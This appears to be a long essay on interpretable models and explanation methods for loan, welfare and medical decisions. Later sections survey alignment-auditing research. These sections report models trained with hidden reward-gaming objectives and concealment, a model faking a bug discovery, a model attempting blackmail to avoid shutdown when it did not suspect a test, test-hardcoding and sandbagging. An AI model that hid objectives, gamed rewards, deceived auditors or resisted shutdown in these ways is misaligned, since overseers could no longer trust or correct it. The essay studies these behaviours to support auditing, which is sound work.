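An applicant has been in her job for eleven months, has never missed a payment, and has enough savings to cover two months. According to her file, repayments take 43 percent of her income. She scores 1 + 1 = 2, and the bank refuses her. Two years later, a reviewer works out from her bank statements and the card, without needing software, that the 43 percent included a car loan she had already paid off. Without the loan, the figure is 36 percent and her score is 1, so the bank should have approved her.

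The reviewer can also check the whole policy. Four yes-or-no questions allow only 16 kinds of applicant, and the bank refuses eight of them under the card. Seven of these have missed a payment. The eighth has a new job, high repayments and little saved, which is how the file described this applicant. A regulator can ask the bank whether it intends to refuse such people, even if none has complained.

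Software can derive a card like this from data, though it may look like something a manager made up. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin gives a five-item card for predicting whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. A program called RiskSLIM chose the items and their points. She also points out that short models give clerks fewer chances to make typing errors. COMPAS, the tool courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 entries. If clerks get one entry in a hundred wrong, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake, compared with about 4 percent of forms with four entries.

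### Rule lists, trees and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. Rudin gives an example with three rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

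The software that found the list, CORELS, searches for the rules that minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. For example, a list of five rules that misclassifies 14.0 percent of past borrowers has a total of 0.190. A sixth rule that cuts the error to 13.5 percent would raise the total to 0.195, so the program leaves it out. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, though CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. Older programs add one condition at a time without looking ahead, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

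In a decision tree, the answer to each question determines which question comes next. A weakness of both trees and rule lists is that they divide people at sharp boundaries, so someone with 23 months in a job may get a different decision from someone with 24.

Additive models can change more gradually. They give each input its own curve and add up the heights of the curves:

score = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(years in job) + *f*₃(savings) + …

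The points card is a simple additive model in which every curve is a single step. In a more detailed model, the curve for years in the job might rise steeply for two years and then level off. A loan officer who saw the curve could object if it dipped at year seven for no apparent reason.

Some additive models also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as income and savings together. Each pair needs a contour map instead of a curve, so a model with fifteen inputs could have up to 105 maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the maps learned by popular methods are too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully or compare with what they know about the field. He proposes forcing each map into a simple hill-like shape, and reports accuracy comparable to that of standard additive models on six datasets. So a bank that calls its model interpretable because it belongs to this family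 has not yet shown that anyone can read it.

### Whether readable models predict as well

Rudin's case for readable models depends heavily on her claim that they usually sacrifice little accuracy. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and debts. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025), she adds that the outcomes must be noisy, meaning that they can differ between people with the same recorded details.

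Noise limits how accurate any model can be. If 100 applicants have identical details and 80 of them repay, the best any model can do is approve them all and be right 80 times. A very flexible model could memorise which 20 defaulted in the training data, but this would not help with the next 100. When much of the outcome is chance, a complex model can improve little on a simple one.

Rudin's own experience fits this. From 2007 she worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. Because engineers could understand the simple model, their comments helped her team correct the data, which improved the model's accuracy.

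*XNNTab* (2025) tests Rudin's claim on seven standard tabular datasets, comparing logistic regression and decision trees with several black boxes. It uses a score from 0 to 1 that averages performance over the possible outcomes. The better of the two simple models came within 0.05 of the best black box on five datasets and trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper also proposes a neural network built to be interpretable, which closed most of the 0.19 gap, although its inventors ran the comparison. Rudin would probably object to the two baselines, since she thinks that linear models are often too simple and that carefully optimised trees do much better than ordinary ones. But a gap of 0.19 is a good reason to test her claim on each problem before relying on it.

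*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when there is little of it, but lose accuracy when many inputs interact. It also reports that boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, generally beat deep networks on tabular data. A bank that uses a deep network for mortgages may therefore have given up readability without getting the most accurate model.

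Choosing a readable model takes some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets for predicting a quantity and seven on 79 datasets for choosing between two classes. For quantities, additive models called explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas did best. For two-class problems, such as repay or default, no method was reliably best, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would be. The study compares readable models mainly with each other, so it can't settle whether they match black boxes. It does suggest that a bank that has tried only a single decision tree has little basis for ruling out readable models.

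Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This rule would make banks look for such a model. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task, but even that would give a regulator a useful figure. If a network decided correctly for 861 of 1,000 test applicants and a points card for 853, the bank would have to explain why eight more correct decisions mattered more than a card that all 1,000 people could check.

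This doesn't extend to most work with images and language, where Rudin agrees that complex neural networks dominate. She attributes this to the low noise in these tasks, since a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Low noise can't be the full explanation, because doctors use networks to read scans even when a scan may predict a disease only roughly. Her other condition, meaningful inputs, seems at least as important. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about it would be easy to read but useless. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, she suggests that image models can still have some interpretability built in, such as by reasoning from similar past cases, but such a model is much harder to check than a points card.

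A bank can sometimes divide the work, for example by using a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages and a points score to make the lending decision.

### Many models with the same accuracy

Rudin explains the success of simple models with what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect: many datasets allow a large number of quite different models that are about equally accurate. If there are enough good models, some of them are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops this into a theory, giving conditions under which a simpler class of models contains one nearly as accurate as the best complex model. The theory relies partly on the ability of simple functions to closely approximate complex ones, so that a large set of good models can include a simple one close to each of several complex ones. This gives a bank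 a reason to search for a simple model but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

The same fact makes accountability harder. Suppose two readable cards each decide correctly for 850 of 1,000 test applicants. Each is wrong about 150 people, so the two could disagree about as many as 300. A woman refused by the first card can read exactly why, but may then learn that the second card, which is just as accurate, would have approved her. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment on Breiman's work, warns that having several equally accurate models can make it difficult to automate decisions with any one of them.

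Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, mostly see having many equally accurate models as an opportunity, because an organisation can choose among them for other qualities. A bank might pick the one with the smallest difference in approval rates between groups, or insist that a higher income never lowers a score. They also accept that having so many models makes explanations less certain. Whichever model the bank picks, accuracy did not settle the choice, and a regulator can ask the bank for its reasons.

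### When retraining changes the rules

A readable model can change a great deal when the bank retrains it. Guidotti and Ruggieri tested this on ten public datasets in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018). For each method and each way of preparing the data, they trained 50 models on slightly different samples and compared which inputs the models used. The choice of inputs varied most among decision trees and least among linear models. Removing weak inputs before training made the models more stable.

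Any two of the 50 training samples shared about nine-tenths of their cases. A bank that retrains after a year with many new applicants might see larger changes, but Guidotti and Ruggieri did not test retraining over time. Their measure also favours some linear models, because it counts an input as used if its weight isn't exactly zero, and common kinds of linear regression give nearly every input a nonzero weight. The weight on income could halve in such a model without the measure showing any change.

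A decision tree can change which inputs it uses and still make mostly the same decisions. If most people with new jobs also have new bank accounts, last year's tree might use the age of the job and this year's the age of the account. The same applicant could then receive two refusals with different reasons, each an accurate description of the tree in use at the time.

Guidotti and Ruggieri want organisations to assess this stability before they rely on a readable model. A bank could do so with little computation by training 50 versions and counting how often each reason for refusal recurs.

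### Smart Check in Amsterdam

The city of Amsterdam tested an interpretable model, Smart Check, on real welfare applications. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Smart Check selected applications for closer investigation, which can involve bank statements, a summons to city hall or an unannounced home visit. More than half of investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that uncovered real errors.

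Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model that did well in the comparison by Billa and colleagues. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says the city chose it over more opaque alternatives. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model's 15 inputs included an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but the city left out gender, nationality and age. The model flagged anyone whose risk score exceeded 0.56.

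Before using it on anyone, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts reinvestigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.58% | 53.04% |
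| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those whose applications needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The city had chosen the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be investigated needlessly, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. By the last measure, Dutch citizens fared worse. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

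To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, which the city had not tried to correct.

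In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications over a few months. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved to be flagged. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. In November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he had stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with an algorithm that had shown such bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about twelve more months of testing. The city went back to its caseworkers without having corrected the biases it had measured in them.

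A longer pilot might have produced a different result. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about one person in five, the margin of error around the 22 percent gap between women and men would run from roughly zero to 50 percent. The accounts also conflict on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says they did, while Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, so nobody could compare the two. A later reviewer would need to know which account is right to judge whether the pilot could show that the model was worse than caseworkers.

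Readability seems to have contributed little to these discoveries. Nobody could have seen a bias against migrants in the curves, because there was no curve for nationality. Someone might have wondered whether migrants tend to have more registered addresses, but the size of any effect depends on who applies and what investigators find. The city learned about the bias by counting wrong flags in each group. Lighthouse Reports had the model and its documentation but still couldn't audit the system without outcome data. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing that data, so city staff ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals.

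Openness about the model had other benefits. A council of benefit recipients and advocates, which later rejected the whole project, persuaded the city to drop several inputs, including age. The council needed only a list of inputs to do that. The journalists could score invented applicants, but they could have done that with a black box too. An applicant who asked why the model had flagged her could have received an exact answer.

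Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because over half of the training cases deserved investigation while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries. A threshold that low would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Comparing the curves before and after the correction might have given the analysts a lead, and a readable model should help most in this kind of search for a cause.

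The city's entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. The pilot had contradicted this almost two years earlier.

### Shapley values

If an organisation keeps its black-box model, it needs another program to explain individual scores. One popular method, SHAP, uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley developed for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among inputs such as income and postcode.

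Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the program knows only the inputs in a set *S*. To find it, the program fixes those inputs at the applicant's values, fills in the rest from other people's applications, and averages the model's outputs. The Shapley value of input *i*, out of *n* inputs, is

φ(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in the set. In words, the program adds the inputs one at a time, records how far the score moves when it adds *i*, and averages that movement over every possible order.

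Suppose a model uses only income and postcode, and its average score is 50. The score becomes 60 given only this applicant's income, 40 given only her postcode, and 45 given both.

| Order | Effect of income | Effect of postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 60 − 50 = +10 | 45 − 60 = −15 |
| Postcode first | 45 − 40 = +5 | 40 − 50 = −10 |
| Average | +7.5 | −12.5 |

The two averages add up to −5, the change from 50 to her score of 45. The bank can tell her that her income raised her score and her postcode lowered it by more.

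That answer depends on whom the program compares her with. The average of 50 came from all applicants. If the bank used only the applicants it approved, the starting value might be 60, with 57 for her income alone, 50 for her postcode alone, and still 45 for both. Her income would then get (−3 − 5) / 2 = −4, and her postcode (−10 − 12) / 2 = −11. The bank would now tell her that her income counted against her, because it is poor compared with the incomes of approved applicants, though good among applicants overall. Both calculations are correct and use the same model.

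She also can't work out from Shapley values how to raise her score. A value of −12.5 for postcode does not mean that moving house would add 12.5 points, because the value is an average over many situations, some very unlike her own. The program may even have combined her details with other people's to produce impossible cases, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

### Counterfactuals and saliency maps

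A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less. An applicant can act on this more easily than on a list of Shapley values, and a reviewer who has the stored model can check it.

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be a copy of the model, which the bank could use instead. This is convincing when the explanation is a simpler model meant to stand in for the original. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, someone who knows this still can't tell whether her own case is in the other 10 percent. But a counterfactual is a much narrower claim, so the statement about $1,000 can be completely true even though it reveals almost nothing else about the model.

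A decision usually has several counterfactual explanations. The same applicant might also have qualified with another year in her job, or with a different postcode. A bank that has to choose one explanation will probably cite her debt rather than her postcode, and she would never learn that her postcode affected the decision, which is what she had most reason to challenge.

For images, programs often produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. A map may show that a patch of lung affected a network's output, but not how the network interpreted the patch. Rudin reproduces an example in which the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for a single photograph of a dog.

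Other methods fit a simple model around one decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares these models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where Newtonian physics fails, but a refused applicant seldom knows where the local model does. If £1,000 more income adds two points to her score in the local model, she may expect £10,000 more to add 20, even though the network's score levels off after the first £3,000. Mittelstadt and colleagues want whoever issues such explanations to test them and state where they hold.

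### Tests of whether the explanations are reliable

The best-known tests of these methods date from 2018 to 2022. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting near the output. A map that explains what the network learned should change when those learned weights are replaced. Some kinds of map did change quickly. Others, including one called guided backpropagation, hardly changed when the upper layers became random.

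In a further test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95 percent of their training examples but did no better than chance on new pictures. Again, some methods gave maps similar to those of a properly trained network. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without learning anything. A doctor could find such a map convincing because it traces the organ neatly, even if the network's diagnosis was a guess. Passing these tests doesn't prove that a map is right, since a map of pure noise would also change with the weights.

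Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied whether different methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they ran into such conflicts in their work. The researchers also compared six methods on four datasets covering tables, text and images. One measure was the share of top inputs that two explanations had in common. If one method lists debt, income and postcode as the three most important inputs and another lists debt, age and savings, they agree on one out of three. The methods often disagreed, and the researchers found no principled way for practitioners to decide which explanation to believe.

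Some of this disagreement is harmless. A Shapley value and the score's sensitivity to small changes are different quantities, so they needn't agree. But in its letter to a refused applicant, a bank won't usually say which one it used.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examines the legal consequences. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation. A bank explaining a refusal to someone who may sue it has other interests, and it also chooses the explanation method, the settings and the comparison group. In the example above, the bank could say either that the applicant's income helped her or that it hurt her, without lying. Researchers have also shown that someone who controls the model can manipulate explanations to hide inputs that matter. Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations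 are unsuitable for meeting legal transparency duties when the two sides have opposing interests.

These studies tested the methods available at the time, and later versions may do better. However, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) still warns that SHAP and similar methods may not reflect a model's actual reasoning, and describes models that are interpretable by design as often preferable for high-stakes decisions on tabular data. It cites work from 2018 and 2019 for the warning, so it suggests that researchers are still worried but adds no new evidence that they are right.

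A legal objection would apply even to explanations that passed every test. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes behind the law's requirement that officials give reasons: better decisions, a fair chance to contest them, respect for the people involved, and greater authority for the decision-maker. A judge who must write down her reasons tends to think more carefully, but a network computes the same score whether or not another program will explain it. They conclude that explanations addressed to the public serve only the last purpose well, by making decisions easier to accept.

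This seems too strong as a verdict on contesting decisions, since an applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her postcode can use that information. The point about care is also less clear than it looks. The network can't become more careful, but the bank's designers might stop using postcodes if they know thousands of letters will mention them.

### What a reviewer can check years later

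For a loan decision, the points card is much better evidence than an explanation computed afterwards. A reviewer who finds the card and the application in a file can repeat the calculation, see every reason that could have counted, and work out what would have changed the result. The bank can't pick a flattering explanation, because there is only one way to calculate the score from the card.

A stored list of Shapley values is weak evidence by itself. The reviewer can check that +7.5 and −12.5 take the score from 50 to 45, but the values −4 and −11 also add up from a different starting point. To check more, she needs the model, the comparison group and the program's settings. Once she has the model, she can vary the application herself, using the bank's explanation only as a suggestion about where to start. A counterfactual is easier to verify, though she would still want to try changes the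 bank did not mention.

A bank that decides from a table of meaningful inputs should need a good reason to choose a network with explanations over a simple model, and a small gain in accuracy probably isn't one. A hospital that uses a network to read scans has no simple model to use instead. If a patient complains about a missed tumour, the reviewer needs the original scan and the exact network that read it. She can then cover the area that the saliency map highlighted, run the network again, and see whether the output changes.

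## Reading the internal workings and written reasoning of large networks

If a hospital or bank has kept the exact network behind a disputed decision, it can let a reviewer change the inputs and watch the output. The reviewer can also record the numbers the network computes in between and try to work out what they represent, which is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability. If the network is a language model, the reviewer can read its written chain of thought without special tools.

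### Activations and features

A network's activations are the numbers its units pass on for a particular input, so they differ between applicants even though the parameters stay the same. In a language model, each token has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Every layer takes this list as input and adds to its values, and after the last layer a fixed calculation turns the list into a probability for each possible next token.

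It would be convenient if each unit, or neuron, stood for one concept. Most don't, because a language model deals with far more concepts than a layer has neurons. The model can still fit them in if each concept has its own pattern across many neurons. In a toy network with two neurons and three concepts, the patterns could be:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 0 |
| Hospitals | −0.5 | 0.87 |
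| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 takes part in all three patterns, so its value alone isn't enough to identify what a text is about. To test for a concept, a researcher multiplies the activations by that concept's pattern and adds the results. A text about debt produces the activations (1, 0), which score 1 for debt and −0.5 for the other two. A text about debt and hospitals produces the sum of their patterns, (0.5, 0.87), which scores 0.5 for each of them and −1 for football. But a text about all three produces (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. The method works only if few concepts occur together, which is true of most texts. Researchers call this arrangement of patterns superposition and each pattern a feature.

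Nobody knows the patterns of a real model in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to find them by rewriting each list of activations *x* as a combination of a few features:

*f* = max(0, *Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Bf* + *b*

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ |*fᵢ*|

Here *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and each column of *B* holds one feature's pattern. The maximum keeps strengths from going negative, which *BehaviorBox* (2025) justifies by arguing that features should be additive. The term ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² penalises errors in reproducing the activations. The term λ Σ |*fᵢ*| penalises the use of many features or strong ones, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

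In the toy network, a debt strength of 1 reproduces (1, 0) exactly. So do strengths of 2 for debt, 1 for hospitals and 1 for football, because the hospital and football patterns together cancel half of the debt. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate debt slightly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a debt strength of 0.95 rather than 1. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the 32 strongest features for each input.

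Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The name is a guess until somebody tests it. If those texts are all overdue bills, for example, researchers might call the feature "debt", although it may respond only to the phrase "final notice".

### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carries out a step of a model's computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced one in a model as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

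That replacement is an intervention, the main way to test a claimed cause. Suppose researchers think a "poor neighbourhood" feature lowers the scores a bank's model gives. They predict that a refused applicant's score will rise without it. They set the feature to zero, leave the application unchanged, and compare the new score with the old one. They should also remove other features of similar strength, since almost any damage to a network can change its output. If the score rises only when the suspected feature is missing, the bank has much better evidence of that feature's effect than its name provides.

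Lindsey and colleagues reported that tracing circuits this way gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which were mostly short ones they had picked themselves. A regulator who wanted a circuit for each of 100 disputed refusals could hardly expect a higher success rate, and she would not get to choose applications that suit the method.

### Audits for hidden objectives

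Even an incomplete method may help an auditor find something. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. It had learned from synthetic documents that these reward models have certain biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. The model exploited the biases and concealed the objective from users. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

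The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only send prompts and read the answers. The game can't show how much of the three teams' success came from interpretability, because the training data described the biases in plain words. This suggests that a bank should give reviewers the training records along with the network.

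Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gave the same puzzle to an automated investigator, which solved it in 13 percent of single runs and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test than one model with one secret. It uses 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model. The team implanted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, in two ways, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An automated investigator, a small language model, examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

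The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent without looking inside the target, by having another model write many varied openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing. These tools made little difference on models trained on example conversations with the same weaker training, and they made results worse by about 3.5 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any of these kinds of target, though they helped in individual cases. For example, the investigator found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat, in 8 with an autoencoder, and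 in 15 with each of two tools that did not look inside the model.

The investigator was part of the difficulty. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder displayed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. An experienced human auditor might have followed that lead, so the benchmark probably understates what the tool could contribute. However, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrowly trained behaviours like these may leave clearer internal traces than problems that arise gradually, which would make real audits harder.

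Anthropic has since used a different tool, the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how small changes to the activations *h* in each layer affect the final activations. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J* for the layer. An auditor multiplies the activations by *J* and applies the model's own last step:

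lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* × norm(*Jh*))

Here norm rescales the activations, *W* turns them into a score for every token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce later, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

The researchers used the lens on conversations from the pre-release audit of Anthropic's model Opus 4.6. In one of them, the model failed to find a bug in a program, so it inserted a fake one and claimed to have discovered it. The lens displayed "panic" and then "fake" around the point where the model changed course, before the model had written anything about deception. An auditor with thousands of pages of transcripts could use such words to decide where to read. The fake bug was also visible in the code, so a careful reader could have caught it without the lens.

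A more informative experiment gave Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so in 180 trials, but in 71 percent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "benchmark" from its activations. Mentions of a test fell to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. A reviewer who had seen only the first results would have overestimated how safely the model behaves when nothing suggests a test. This is a serious problem for long-term review, because a model may be more likely to suspect a test during an annual audit than in ordinary use.

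Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model from Marks and colleagues' game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers already knew the objective and chose which two words to count. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran their own game, in which auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed. Sparse autoencoders and some other methods looked promising afterwards, when everyone knew which models were underperforming. The researchers did not count this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked in a blind audit.

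Blind tests can also be too easy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated auditor identified three saboteur models and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, so the result provides little evidence about models like those in *AuditBench*.

### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

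Assuring the public that no hidden problems remain is a more ambitious aim than finding some of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pursued this aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He thought very powerful AI might arrive before anyone could understand it, and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems by 2027.

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, explains the reasoning behind such hopes, which he once shared. A sufficiently capable deceptive system could give examiners every answer they want to hear, but faking the computation behind those answers would be much harder, so examiners should look there. Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than testing. Interpretability tools also have errors, and superposition makes it hard to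 be sure what any part of a network does. An auditor who finds no circuit for deception may have missed it, and Nanda asks whether she would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule it out.

A reader replied that understanding 99.9 percent would be enough, because one could run only the understood part and leave out the rest, including anything hidden there. Another objected that the understood part could still carry unwanted information, for example in the exact strengths of its features. They disagree about what "understanding" means, and today's methods are too far from 99.9 percent to settle the question.

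Another objection to the tests described above is that companies put far more effort into making commercial models sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. A commercial model's answers may therefore reveal less than a test model's, while its activations reveal about as much. If so, *AuditBench* would overstate how well black-box tools work in audits of commercial systems. Nobody has shown this, but the possibility is a good reason not to abandon internal methods because of one benchmark.

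Nanda doesn't want to abandon them either. He favours using several imperfect methods that tend to fail in different ways, but he doubts that any combination could give high assurance about a system far more intelligent than its examiners. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse at detecting harmful intent in prompts than probes, which are weighted sums of activations trained to detect one thing. The team also made research on autoencoders a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it said it would concentrate on problems where it could measure progress, rather than on reverse-engineering whole networks. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

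Most people who review a bank or a hospital need to find out whether a system treated someone wrongly, which doesn't require the kind of assurance that Amodei and Nanda disagree about. A reviewer can use a feature such as "poor neighbourhood" to decide what to test without having to trust the autoencoder that found it.

An explanation has to meet a higher standard when the bank gives it to an applicant as the reason for a refusal, and a further difficulty is that several explanations may fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on toy tasks so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. If a circuit that runs through income and another that runs through address fit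 equally well, a bank might be able to present whichever is easier to defend, as it can with post-hoc explanations.

These networks were tiny, and larger ones might leave either more or less room for rival explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies language models from three families and finds that even the method of intervention affects the results. Setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with those from another prompt gave completely conflicting results about the same neurons. One possible reason is that a neuron may almost never be zero in normal use, so setting it to zero puts the network in a state it wouldn't otherwise reach. Another is redundancy. If two groups of neurons can each do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

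Non-uniqueness is less of a problem for detection and repair. If removing a group of neurons changes the refusal under both kinds of intervention, those neurons affect the refusal, even if other things do too. But the bank can't tell the applicant that those neurons are the whole reason for it.

### Chain of thought as readable evidence

A chain of thought is much easier to use than an autoencoder. A loan officer can read that a model misread the monthly income on an applicant's form as £3,400 instead of £4,300, and correct the mistake immediately. A reviewer can search millions of stored chains for the word "postcode". In these respects the text resembles the notes a human official leaves in a file.

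Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that a model's written reasoning often leaves out something that changed its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought included it. On average, it did in 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek's R1.

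Their experiment concerns faithfulness, which is whether the text reports what influenced the answer. A model can more easily be unfaithful about a hint than about a long calculation. Nanda thinks that when a task is near the limit of a model's ability, the model probably has to write down intermediate steps, so the text will contain important information. A bank's model that works out repayments over 25 years may well depend on what it writes. But it needs no intermediate steps to favour graduates of famous universities, as the models in Facchini's start-up experiment did. The biases that most concern an ethical reviewer may therefore be among the easiest for a model to leave out of its text.

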